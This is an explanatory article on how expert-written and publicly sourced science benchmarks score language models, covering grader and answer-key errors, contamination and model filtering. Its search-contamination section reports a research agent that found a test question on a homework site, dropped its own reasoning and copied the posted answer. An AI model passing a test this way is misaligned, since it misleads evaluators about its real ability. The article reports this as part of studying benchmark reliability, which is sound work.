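# Expert-written and expert-reviewed science and engineering benchmarks, and what they show about the reliability of language models

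## What a benchmark score is made of

A benchmark for language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) is a fixed set of problems and a rule for scoring the answers. Evaluators give every model the same problems and report the share each one gets right. Science and engineering benchmarks cover physics, chemistry, biology, programming and related fields. Some are publicly sourced, meaning their makers took or adapted the problems from exams, textbooks, websites or code repositories that anyone can open. Others are expert-written, meaning people trained in the field wrote the problems for the benchmark.

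A benchmark score depends not only on the model but also on the problems, the stored answers and the marking. A fault in any of these three changes the score just as a gap in the model's knowledge would, so a score of 60% does not necessarily mean that the model can solve 60% of similar problems.

### From a problem to a score

In one mechanics exercise from PHYBench, a physics benchmark with problems up to Olympiad difficulty, three identical balls sit on a smooth table, touching one another, and a rope binds them together at the height of their centers. A fourth identical ball rests on top. Each ball weighs *P*, and the task is to find the tension in the rope.

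That is the *problem*, which is one question or task with everything the model receives to solve it. The *reference answer* is the answer that the benchmark stores as correct, in this case $\sqrt{6}P/18$. The *grader* decides whether the model's answer counts as correct, and it can be a rule, a program, a suite of tests, another language model or a person. Most science benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong, and the *score* is the share of problems marked right.

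*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, where the task is answering grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the stored answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The score is direct evidence only of how well a model answers those problems, and any conclusion about its reasoning is an inference.

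### Three ways to be marked wrong

GPT-5.6-Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, gave $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ for the rope tension in a PHYBench problem. This equals the reference answer, $\sqrt{6}P/18$, but PHYBench's grader, a program that scores answers by the edit distance between two expressions, gave it zero. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the case as a *grader error*, a wrong verdict on a sound problem. Grader errors usually happen this way, with the grader rejecting a correct answer because of how the model wrote it.

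A *benchmark error* is a defect in the problem statement or the reference answer. CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, included one about the Kitaev honeycomb model, a standard model of interacting spins on a lattice. Solvers had to compute the lowest energy to three decimal places. The problem statement set the coupling strengths to 1 but didn't specify whether they multiply Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each term in the energy contains two of these operators, so the two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. A physicist could therefore solve the problem correctly and still not match the reference answer. Ansari and colleagues count an unstated assumption as a defect only if the answer depends on it and a reader can't infer it from the text.

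The remaining wrong answers are *model errors*, which are wrong answers to sound problems with correct reference answers. One problem in Humanity's Last Exam, a large benchmark written by academics, required the sum of three symmetry factors from quantum field theory. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol found the correct factors (48, 16 and 128) but then added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves.

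The order in which reviewers apply these labels affects what the results mean. In an *audit*, a check of a benchmark's problems, answers and grading after its release, Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine the problem and reference answer first. If either was defective, the physicists recorded a benchmark error, whatever the model had written. Some of the model's answers in these cases would surely have been wrong on a repaired problem too. The count of benchmark errors is therefore the number of grades that are uninformative about the model, not the number of correct answers that were marked wrong.

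A benchmark score can also overstate a model's ability. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options scores 25% on average. A bigger worry is *contamination*, a model's exposure to a benchmark's problems or answers, either in training or through web search during the test. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the CritPt benchmark, explains how this happens in training. Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, which often includes public exam material. A model can then recall an answer that it could not have derived, and the final answer looks the same either way.

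### The arithmetic of a flawed score

Suppose that a share *e* of a benchmark's problems is faulty. The model solves a share *p* of the sound ones, the grader rejects a share *g* of correct answers, and on a faulty problem the model matches the stored answer with chance *m*. The observed score is then

$$S = (1-e)\,p\,(1-g) + e\,m$$

The first term covers sound problems that the model solves and the grader accepts. The second covers faulty problems where the model gives the stored answer anyway, perhaps because it guessed the author's intended reading or made the same mistake as the author.

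If *e* = 0.2, *p* = 0.9, *g* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.1, the first term is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684 and the second is 0.02. The model scores 70.4%, even though it solves 90% of the sound problems. Of the 29.6 points it loses, 18 are due to faulty problems, 8 to its own errors and 3.6 to the grader.

On the same benchmark, a perfect model with a perfect grader (*p* = 1, *g* = 0) scores 82%. A model can score higher only by matching more of the faulty answers.

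That ceiling hides *saturation*, the point at which the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. People tend to look for saturation near 100%, but here it occurs at 82%, so a model that scores 80% appears to have a fifth of the material still to learn even though it is near the ceiling. Measured differences between models also shrink, since a real gain of 5 points in *p* raises the score by only 3.8.

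The same defects matter more as models improve. A weaker model with *p* = 0.3 would score 24.8% on this benchmark, and faulty problems would account for about a quarter of the points it lost. For the model with *p* = 0.9, they account for about 60%. A benchmark with a fifth of its problems broken can therefore be a tolerable guide for years and then become a bad one, even though the benchmark itself hasn't changed. This is probably part of why expert audits have clustered in 2025 and 2026, and why several traced many low scores to faulty problems, answer keys or graders.

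The formula is crude. It leaves out graders that accept wrong answers, and it treats *m* as a constant. It also takes *e* as known, when finding *e* takes the most work, because someone competent has to work through the problems. Still, it helps in thinking about contamination. A model that has seen the problems will have a higher *p* on the benchmark than on fresh problems of the same kind. A model that has seen the answer key will also have a higher *m*, because it reproduces even the wrong answers. With *m* = 1 in the example, the score rises to 88.4%, which is more than a perfect physicist would get. A score that high is a warning sign, but it can be recognized only if someone has estimated what a perfect physicist would get.

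### One attempt or several

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Evaluators deal with this by running each problem *k* times, and they summarize the results in three ways:

- **mean@k** is the average accuracy over the *k* attempts.
- **pass@k** is the share of problems solved at least once.
- **pass^k** is the share of problems solved every time.

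If a model solves a problem with probability $q$ on each independent attempt, that problem contributes on average $q$ to mean@k, $1-(1-q)^k$ to pass@k, and $q^k$ to pass^k.

The three scores can differ widely. Two models could both have a mean@4 of 90%. If the first always solves 90% of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@4 and pass^4 are also 90%. If the second has a 90% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, its pass@4 is 99.99% but its pass^4 is only 65.6%. A user could learn which kinds of problem not to give the first model, but would have to check all of the second model's answers.

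Real models fall in between. GPT-5.6-Sol had a pass@4 of 91.4% and a mean@4 of 78.7% on the 116 physics problems in Humanity's Last Exam that remained after reviewers removed those they found faulty. Ansari and colleagues treat mean@4 as the better predictor of a single try, which seems right, since a user with only one answer can't tell whether it came from a good attempt. Zhu and colleagues use a stricter standard, calling a problem "consistently solved" if at least four of five runs succeed, though they add that five runs are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

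Labels vary across the field. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis reports most of its results as "pass@1" but averages them over repeated runs, which makes them mean@k scores. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it scores one of its data-analysis tests by pass^5, where a task counts only if all five attempts succeed.

### Two meanings of reliability

Discussions of "reliability" in this subject confuse how dependably a model solves problems of a given kind over repeated attempts with how well a benchmark's score measures that dependability. The quantities *p* and pass^k describe the first.

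Repetition helps with the first question but does little for the second. The perfect model from the example would score about 82% on every one of a thousand runs. Averaging over runs removes the random variation between attempts, but the wrong reference answers are the same every time, so a very stable score can still be inaccurate.

Psychologists faced the second question long ago, when they began to test for things like intelligence and personality. They call such a quantity a *construct*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the idea to language models: a capability is a construct, and nobody can measure it directly the way they can measure height. Each benchmark score partly reflects the capability and partly reflects the benchmark's own errors. If several benchmarks are meant to measure mathematical reasoning but their scores do not rise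 and fall together, at least some of them are measuring something else. Agreement is only limited evidence that they measure the capability, though, because benchmarks that share a flaw, such as a grader that rejects unusual notation, can agree for that reason alone.

Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

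A low benchmark score can result from faulty problems or grading as well as from an unreliable model. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues concluded from results on CritPt that researchers could not yet trust language models to reason consistently in high-stakes work. That may well have been true of the models of the time, but the inference depends on the quality of the benchmark. A later audit gave GPT-5.6-Sol a *corrected score* (one measured after repairing or removing faulty problems and fixing the grading) of 87.5% on 54 CritPt problems, compared with a reported 32.3% on the full 70.

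### How the problems moved from students to specialists

Benchmarks shaped AI research long before language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, describes a 1987 speech-recognition test by DARPA, the US defense research agency. The AI systems of the day did no better than simple statistical methods, which contributed to a loss of interest and funding. In 2012, a neural network's clear win on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, helped revive both.

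*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the landmark benchmark for language models. Graduate and undergraduate students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice problems in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The largest version of GPT-3, then the leading model, scored 43.9%. The paper put expert-level performance at roughly 89.8%, partly by educated guess. By the start of 2025 the best models scored above 90%. Neither MMLU nor its successor GPQA is among the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's current index.

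Two weaknesses of MMLU shaped the design of later benchmarks. It was saturated, and its problems were already on the internet, where models get training data. Having experts write new problems seemed to address both weaknesses. Someone who works in a field can write problems harder than those in any practice exam, and a newly written problem cannot already be in the training data.

GPQA, from 2023, took this route. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-option problems that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof". Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65%. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, with web access and an average of more than half an hour per problem. GPT-4 scored 39%. *COMPOSITE-STEM* (Waters, Nuzzi and Looram, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.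 On the hardest 198 problems, the best score listed in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is now 96.3%, from GPT-6 Astra.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) raised both the difficulty and the number of experts. It drew on nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions and kept only problems that the models of the day failed. The 2,500 problems cover mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. Scores at release ran from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the problems without images. The highest score on the tracking site AI Stats is 64.7%, which Claude Mythos Preview reached with tools in April 2026. Phan, Gatti and colleagues published the problems but held back a private set to detect overfitting, and Waters and colleagues now call contamination of the benchmark a real concern.

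CritPt, also from 2025, is kept more secret and covers a narrower subject. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 problems based on their own research, and each problem took over 40 hours of expert work. The makers published the solution to one problem and kept the other 70 solutions on a grading server. Zhu and colleagues found that the best model, GPT-5, averaged 5.7% unaided and 12.6% with code execution and web search. With those tools, it consistently solved 10% of the problems. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* now lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the best model on the same 70 problems, at 35.7%, and notes that the makers have since released a revised version.

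Each of these steps made the problems harder to look up, but also left fewer people able to notice a mistake in them. A good student can catch a wrong answer key in a practice exam, but it took a physicist who knew the model to catch the missing convention in the honeycomb problem. Ansari and colleagues could check only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems, even with Yale's physics faculty and their research groups to draw on, because they ran out of reviewers in the right subfields.

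## Where the problems come from

Makers of science benchmarks can take problems from public websites, exams, textbooks or university courses, or ask people to write new ones. Many combine several sources. Among the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 43.3% included new handwritten problems, 42.6% reused problems from earlier benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing material, and 31.2% included problems that a language model had generated. About a third relied on a single source.

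A problem's source affects both how many people have checked it and how many models have trained on it, and the two tend to rise together. If thousands of students have worked through a problem, its worst mistakes have probably been corrected, but it is probably also on the internet. A problem that a physicist wrote last month is in no model's training data, but possibly nobody else has solved it.

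### Websites and code repositories

Benchmark makers like public data because it can supply problems that working programmers have already faced and solved. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, uses bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each came with the code change that resolved it and tests to check the result.

The drawback is that nobody wrote this material as a test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a code change that fixed three separate bugs. The problem statement describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so a model that fixes only the described bug fails. The bug report, discussion and fix are also public, so they may have been in a model's training data.

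### Exams and olympiads

Exams are a ready source of benchmark problems, since subject experts write them and they often come with official solutions, a marking scheme and the scores of the people who sat them. In *ScienceArena*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from thirteen recent competitions in physics, chemistry and biology, including the 2025 and 2026 International Physics and Chemistry Olympiads. They could compare models directly with students. For instance, a gold medal at the 2025 physics olympiad took 23.4 of the 30 theory points.

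The hard part is converting the olympiad papers, which are PDFs full of formulas, plots and drawings of molecules. A curator collected the official files, and software extracted their contents and sorted them into fields (question, answer, marking scheme, maximum score). Former olympiad medallists then checked the text, figures, answers and point totals before each part of a problem went into the benchmark.

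A mistake in this process looks just like a mistake by the model. Zhao and colleagues gave 12 models 12 sub-questions that depend on an image. The models averaged 72.8% when they saw the image, 71.7% when they got a careful description in words, and 49.9% when they got neither. A benchmark maker who lost the figures would therefore underrate the models by about 23 points on questions like these. In chemistry, the models scored about 5 points lower with even a careful description than with the image.

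Exams also cover a field unevenly, because they are designed to rank students in a few hours. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score doesn't predict how it will do with large numbers. ScienceArena leaves out the practical half of the olympiads, which needs laboratory equipment.

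### Course material that instructors have tested

*Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds its benchmark, CFE-Bench, from homework, quizzes and exams on public university course pages, together with the instructors' solutions. The benchmark has 449 problems in more than 20 subjects, 305 with text only and 144 with images. Physics and mathematics account for 211 of the text-only problems. CFE-Bench uses *vetted source material*, meaning existing problems that people have already checked by using them.

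In one problem, a heavy block of mass $M$ slides toward a small puck of mass $m$, which sits at rest a distance $L$ from a wall. The puck bounces back and forth between the block and the wall, faster each time, until it stops the block. The task is to find the block's closest distance to the wall, which is $L\sqrt{m/M}$.

The problem statement warns that the adiabatic theorem, the usual shortcut, is not enough here because it applies to slow changes and these collisions are abrupt. The shortcut treats the product of the puck's speed and the block's distance from the wall as constant. A student who applies it from the first collision, when the puck leaves at twice the block's speed, gets $2L\sqrt{m/M}$, which is twice the correct answer. An instructor typically adds a warning like this after marking many answers that took the shortcut.

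Gao and colleagues argue for using course material because years of use often remove the kinds of errors and ambiguities that remain in newly written problems, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam. This is plausible, since an instructor who sets the same problem every year will hear from students who lost marks for a correct answer.

The paper's main text gives no error rate for the raw material, but the checking procedure suggests that much still needed fixing after classroom use. Seventeen annotators with a master's degree or higher spent 945 hours screening, revising and checking the problems. The team removed duplicates, ambiguous problems and easy ones, confirmed that each answer was well defined, and checked each solution step by step. The 945 hours come to about two for each of the 449 problems kept, though some of that time went on problems that were dropped.

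Course problems also lose context when they are used outside the course. Students know from the lectures which sign convention their instructor uses, and during an exam they can usually ask what a symbol means. An ambiguity can therefore go unnoticed for years because everyone in the course resolves it the same way. A model that sees only the problem statement has to guess. The missing convention in CritPt's honeycomb problem is an example, since it would probably have gone unnoticed in a course that always used Pauli matrices.

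Classroom use also doesn't prevent contamination. Gao and colleagues collected the problems from public web pages, where companies gathering training text could also have found them. CFE-Bench is therefore a publicly sourced benchmark, however carefully its makers cleaned it. The main text reports no contamination test. The best model in February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.7% of the problems right, so it clearly hadn't memorized the whole set, but some of its correct answers could still have come from memory.

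### Extracting problems from textbooks

Textbook problems have usually been through an editor and several years of readers, but extracting them from the book introduces errors. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) documents this in detail. Its problems all come from one graduate textbook and cover heat shield calculations for hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

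The extraction software was set to miss as few problems as possible. It produced 4,560 candidates, of which about a quarter were estimated to be real problems. Some of the rest were ordinary paragraphs that contained numbers. In others, the software had read the Greek letter β as the numeral 3, or had taken axis labels and coordinates from a figure as the given data. A reference to "Eq. (6-85)" could become a problem whose given quantities were 6 and 85.

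Removing duplicates and repairing misread characters cut the pool to about 2,200 problems. Filtering out false problems by rule and adding a few by hand left 2,250, and an automated check that each problem had a named target and enough data left 1,930. Experts then read these problems, which had passed every automated check, and rejected 770 of them (40%). After a round of repairs and a last review in which all three reviewers had to agree, the final set had 420 problems.

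Zheng and colleagues also kept an earlier, noisier version with 810 problems to measure what the last round of cleaning changed. Their main score is a language model's rating of each solution's quality, out of 100. All six models they compared scored higher on the clean set, by 1.6 to 6.6 points. GPT-5.2 ranked first on both sets, while GPT-5.1 rose from fourth on the noisy set to second on the clean one, overtaking GLM-5. For the two models they analyzed in more detail, the noisy set most lowered the scores for reading off the given quantities and keeping units consistent, as one would expect when those quantities are garbled or missing.

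Some of the gain may have come from the final review removing hard problems along with broken ones. In the formula from the previous section, *m* is the same for every model, so faulty problems lower all the scores without changing the ranking. The change in ranking therefore means that either the models differ in how they cope with faulty problems or chance played a part.

### Generating problems from textbook chapters

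Benchmark makers can also have a language model write new problems from a textbook's explanations. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, using three machine-learning textbooks and two finance textbooks. They removed the end-of-chapter exercises so that the model wouldn't copy them. For each problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a chain of solution steps based on the chapter, then a multiple-choice question that those steps solve. Claude Opus 4.6 checked the steps and the answer options, and faulty drafts went back for repair. This produced 1,854 problems from 84 chapters for about $515 in model usage.

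Experts then independently solved two samples of the problems and compared their answers with the reference answers. One sample was random, and the other consisted of problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong. This took 118 hours, or about 24 minutes per problem. The table gives the number of wrong reference answers the experts found.

| Benchmark | Random sample | Problems that a strong model got wrong |
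|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 of 100 | 1 of 15 |
| Corporate finance | 0 of 80 | 0 of 47 |
| Personal finance | 0 of 22 | 1 of 26 |

The second sample consists of problems on which strong models were marked wrong. Faulty problems should be more common in this group, because a strong model will often solve a problem correctly and lose the point when the stored answer is wrong. The experts found only 2 faulty problems among the 88, which suggests that nearly all of the misses were real model errors.

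This sample may leave out some faulty problems, because the two models whose misses defined it also wrote and checked the problems. A model that misremembers a constant when writing a problem may misremember it the same way when answering, and the faulty problem then never shows up as a miss. This is a real concern because all three errors in the machine-learning random sample involved a missing or misapplied constant, normalization or scaling factor.

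The random sample doesn't have this weakness, but it is small. Zero errors in 22 problems is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%. The finance reviewer was a PhD student and the machine-learning reviewer had a PhD. Neither benchmark covers a physical science, where a problem often depends on a diagram or an unstated convention. Still, a 3% error rate is impressive at this price, and generation also makes it cheap to replace the whole set once models have seen it.

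### Unpublished research and commissioned problems

The remaining option is to ask experts to write new problems. Bean and colleagues recommend new datasets over reused ones because their makers can choose what to test and the risk of contamination is lower.

Such problems take a lot of work to produce. The 71 problems in CritPt, which physicists drew from their own research, took more than 2,800 hours. That is three times the annotation effort of CFE-Bench, which has six times as many problems. For its GDPval benchmark, OpenAI commissioned experts to write the tasks privately and pays trained reviewers to grade the solutions. It calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

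New problems also start with no history of use, so whatever checking they get has to happen before release.

### How to tell whether a model has seen a problem

Developers of the leading models don't publish their training data, so evidence of contamination is mostly indirect. One way to look for it is to write a new test that closely matches the old one and compare the scores. Islam and colleagues cite a 2024 study that did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found that accuracy fell by up to 13% for some families of models.

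Another method, for multiple-choice tests, is to hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject doesn't help much, because many wrong answers are possible, so a model that reproduces the exact wording has probably seen the test. A 2024 study that Islam and colleagues cite found that GPT-4 could do this for 57% of the MMLU problems tested. When Islam and colleagues ran the test themselves, three leading models correctly guessed far fewer options on the newly generated problems than on older benchmarks. The models still guessed some of the new ones, perhaps because some sets of options follow a pattern that a model can continue.

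OpenAI tested more directly for memorized solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench problems that it released in 2024. For each problem, GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, tests and official fix, and then had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash to reveal details that a model could produce only if it had seen the problem before. A judge model rated how much they revealed. Since GPT-5 had the answer and might have given it away, a second judge checked for that in the strongest cases.

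All three models reproduced either the official fix or verbatim details of the problem statement for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change to the astronomy library Astropy, including the file and method, and quoted the programmer's comment above it word for word. Given a short phrase from one task's description, GPT-5.2 wrote out the condition that the official fix added. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected pattern for validating usernames in Django, a web framework.

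Contamination can let a model pass even faulty problems. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. A solution could pass one of them only by using a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement doesn't require. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. In the formula, this is a high *m*, because the model matched the hidden answer on a problem that a programmer without inside knowledge would fail.

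This evidence shows contamination, but OpenAI doesn't report what share of the tasks each model had memorized or how many points this added to its score. Using the same method, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, where no model could reproduce a complete fix. Because of these findings, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

### Finding the answer during the test

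A model with web access can also come across the answer while taking the test. This is easier to study because the search log shows which pages the model opened. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this on six medical benchmarks. They mostly used Tongyi Deep Research, a system that runs many searches before answering and whose full log can be inspected.

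They used a list of web-address patterns to detect search results that point to a copy of the benchmark, and measured shared text to detect pages that contain the question or its source. To detect pages that contain both the question and its answer, they had a language model read the page. On one dataset, the model found 83.3% of the cases that human annotators had identified, with no false alarms, so the counts are more likely too low than too high.

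On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the system found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions. Its working answer was right 19% of the time before it opened a page containing the answer, and 79% of the time on the next turn. In one log from another benchmark, it found the question on Chegg, a homework-help site, dropped its own reasoning and used the posted answer.

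Newer and harder problems leaked much less. Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated the score by up to 4% on a set of 149 problems from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems to be the gap between the system's scores of 24.8% on all 149 problems and 20.8% on the 77 where no search result pointed to the benchmark. But the system found an answer for only three of the 149, so leaked answers can't have added more than about two points. The rest of the gap may be because the 77 problems were harder.

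Leaks don't always change the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 problems from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, because it could already answer nearly all of them. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) proposes checking whether a system depends on what it receives by comparing how its score changes when it gets the correct value and when it gets a matched incorrect one.

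### Fresh exams and private test sets

The easiest defence is to help developers keep a benchmark out of their training data. Makers can include a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the benchmark's files and remove them. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends this for new benchmarks, along with holding back a subset of the problems and searching common training collections for the material. A canary string works only if everyone who copies the problems also copies the string, and if developers filter for it. To limit leaks through web search, Wang and colleagues recommend requiring registration to download a benchmark, banning users from reposting it, and having all systems search the same closed collection of documents.

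Fresh exams avoid contamination for a while, since a model can't have trained on an exam that didn't exist yet, but it is hard to know what a model has trained on. All fourteen models in ScienceArena's main comparison date from May 2026 or earlier, and the newest exams are from July 2026. But Zhao and colleagues don't call these results uncontaminated, because they didn't know the models' training cutoffs or exactly which version each service was running.

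Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only case they single out as a holdout based on release date. Its stable version came out in June 2025, a few weeks before that year's olympiads. It scored 24.1 out of 30 in physics, where the gold-medal threshold was 23.4, and 36.71 out of 60 in chemistry, where the threshold was 36.6.

Fresh exams also require repeated work, because someone has to convert and check each one, and it is no longer a clean test once the next generation of models has trained on it. A fresh exam isn't necessarily difficult, either. Six of the fourteen models scored 29.75 out of 30 on the 2026 physics olympiad, so the exam did not distinguish between them even though it was only weeks old.

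A private test set, like the one held back from Humanity's Last Exam, stays useful longer than a public one. But the problems don't stay completely private, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company that runs it. Bean and colleagues also point to a slower form of contamination, which can happen even if nobody trains on the problems. Developers adopt techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, and over time their models become suited to that test.

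Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Anyone who notices a wrong answer in a public benchmark can report it, but outside experts can check a private answer key only if its makers share it.

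## Writing new problems and filtering them against models

Instructors can fix a course problem after students complain about it, but a newly written problem has not been tried on a class, so the makers of expert-written benchmarks have to find faults in the drafts. They choose the authors, tell them what a usable problem needs, and decide which drafts to keep. Many now use a *model filter*, keeping a draft only if existing models fail to solve it. The filter ensures that the benchmark is hard when it comes out, but it also raises the share of faulty problems, because models also appear to fail when the reference answer is wrong.

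### Who writes the problems

Humanity's Last Exam began with an open call for problems. Each submission needed a problem statement, a reference answer, a detailed solution, and the author's name and affiliation. Phan and colleagues offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best problems and $500 for each of the next 500. The organizers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, also offered co-authorship of the resulting paper to anyone with an accepted problem. *Nature* published the paper in 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

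Other benchmark makers recruit problem writers by invitation. For CMT-Benchmark, Pan, Berg and colleagues (2025) assembled a panel of postdocs and professors in condensed matter theory, which studies how large numbers of interacting particles produce effects such as magnetism and superconductivity. The panel wrote 50 problems that they would expect members of their own research groups to solve. CritPt's physicists came from 30 institutions and ranged from senior PhD students to professors. Before the physicists wrote any problems, the coordinators spent at least an hour introducing each of them to language models and the criteria for a good problem.

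*FrontierScience*, by Wang, Lin and colleagues, describes OpenAI's two-part benchmark. Forty-two former medallists and national team coaches, who had won 108 international medals between them, wrote the olympiad-style problems. Forty-five scientists wrote the research problems, aiming for tasks that would take a researcher at least three to five hours.

Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues built *HARDMath2* with students in a graduate course in applied mathematics at Harvard. Each week, every student had to write at least one problem that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash couldn't solve. At the end of the course, each student took an oral exam on a problem they had submitted, which gave them a strong reason to understand their own solutions. The benchmark has 211 problems, some of them adapted from textbooks.

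### What a usable problem needs

A benchmark problem must have a single correct answer. Harvard students found early on that they couldn't just ask for a series expansion, which approximates a function by a sum of ever smaller terms. A solver could stop after one term or after five and be right either way, so the problem has to state how many terms to give. The grading program helped enforce this precision because it needed a list of every variable in the answer, and students had to define each one in the problem statement.

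The problem must also state its conventions. CritPt required problem writers to specify all symbols, conventions and units, and FrontierScience's guidelines required them to specify every variable and unit used in the final answer. Even so, CritPt's honeycomb problem got through the benchmark's reviews with its convention missing. Writers can easily miss this sort of gap because they fill in the usual convention without thinking.

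Sometimes the fault is a single character. The HARDMath2 paper prints a sample problem that asks for an approximate solution, for small $\epsilon$, of

$$\epsilon y'' - xy + x^3y = 0, \qquad y(0)=A,\quad y(1)=B.$$

The printed solution, however, solves the equation with $-xy'$ in the middle, where $y'$ is the slope of $y$, so the printed problem is missing a prime. The reference answer follows the curve $Ae^{x^3/3}$ across most of the interval, while the solution of the equation as printed drops to almost zero everywhere except near the two ends. A correct solution to the printed problem would therefore not match the reference answer.

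A good problem also has an answer that is hard to guess. Zhu and colleagues point out that physics results often take familiar values such as 0, 1/2 or π, whatever the details of the system, so a model can guess them. They therefore had problem writers ask for quantities that a model would get right only with a correct derivation. In CritPt's published example, on detecting errors in a quantum computer, the answer is one minus a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials in the error rate, with coefficients such as 253952/50625. When a writer couldn't avoid a yes/no question, the problem combined several related questions and gave credit only if all the answers were right.

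Multiple-choice problems need to be hard to guess. Humanity's Last Exam required at least five options, which gives a random guess a 20% chance at best. It also encouraged problem writers to change a problem, for example by adding options, if a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Some problems in CMT-Benchmark ask for every correct option. With five options, there are 31 ways to choose one or more, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time.

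Finally, nobody should be able to look the answer up. CritPt's problems change the setup of a published result, apply a known method to a new system, or ask for a calculation that a paper skips. This seems to have worked, since giving GPT-5 web search on top of code execution raised its score only from 10.6% to 12.6%. Phan and colleagues checked for searchable answers after release by looking for problems that a model solved with search but missed without it. They reviewed these by hand and removed the ones that were easy to find online.

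Making an answer unsearchable can also make it hard to check. Another physicist can check a derived answer by redoing the derivation. But Phan and colleagues also wanted problems based on contributors' own hands-on experiments, and a reviewer can check those answers only by repeating the experiment. Otherwise, the reviewer has to trust the author or reject the problem.

### Drafting against live models

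Humanity's Last Exam tested each draft problem on models before any human reviewed it. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the problem had no image. GPT-4o also graded each response against the writer's answer. A problem with a short written answer went forward only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice problem could go forward if one model got it right, since that might have been luck.

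The system logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped the models and went to human reviewers. According to the *Nature* paper, reviewers cut these to 6,000 candidates and then to the 2,500 public problems. They did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes, so much of the responsibility for a correct answer stayed with the problem's author.

Pan and colleagues' panel wrote problems in a shared Google Sheet with an extension that ran a draft on GPT-4o and three of Google's Gemini models (2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and graded the responses. Authors could see at once whether a draft was too easy, and they made it harder step by step until all four models failed. The responses also exposed ambiguous wording, which authors then fixed. A second author checked the problem and its solution only after every model had failed.

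Working this way, the panel learned that models handled textbook examples well but often failed after a small change. In one case, an external field had already removed a magnetic model's symmetry, but some language models still predicted that the symmetry would break at a phase transition. An error like this shows a gap in understanding. Pan and colleagues later tested 17 models, and GPT-5, which was not on the sheet, scored highest with 30%.

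The Harvard students used an earlier version of the same kind of spreadsheet, and Roggeveen and colleagues describe three of their tactics. One was to disguise a familiar equation. For example, a student could rewrite the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes how a population spreads while it grows, as seen by a moving observer, and models often failed to recognize it. Another was to add a complicated term that equals zero for the intended solution, which led models to abandon a correct guess. The third was to set problems whose starting conditions fix the constants in the answer, because models tended to find the general solution and stop there.

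The second tactic, building an equation around a chosen solution, takes particular care because the author knows that the solution works but not that it is the only one. The problem also needs conditions that rule out any others.

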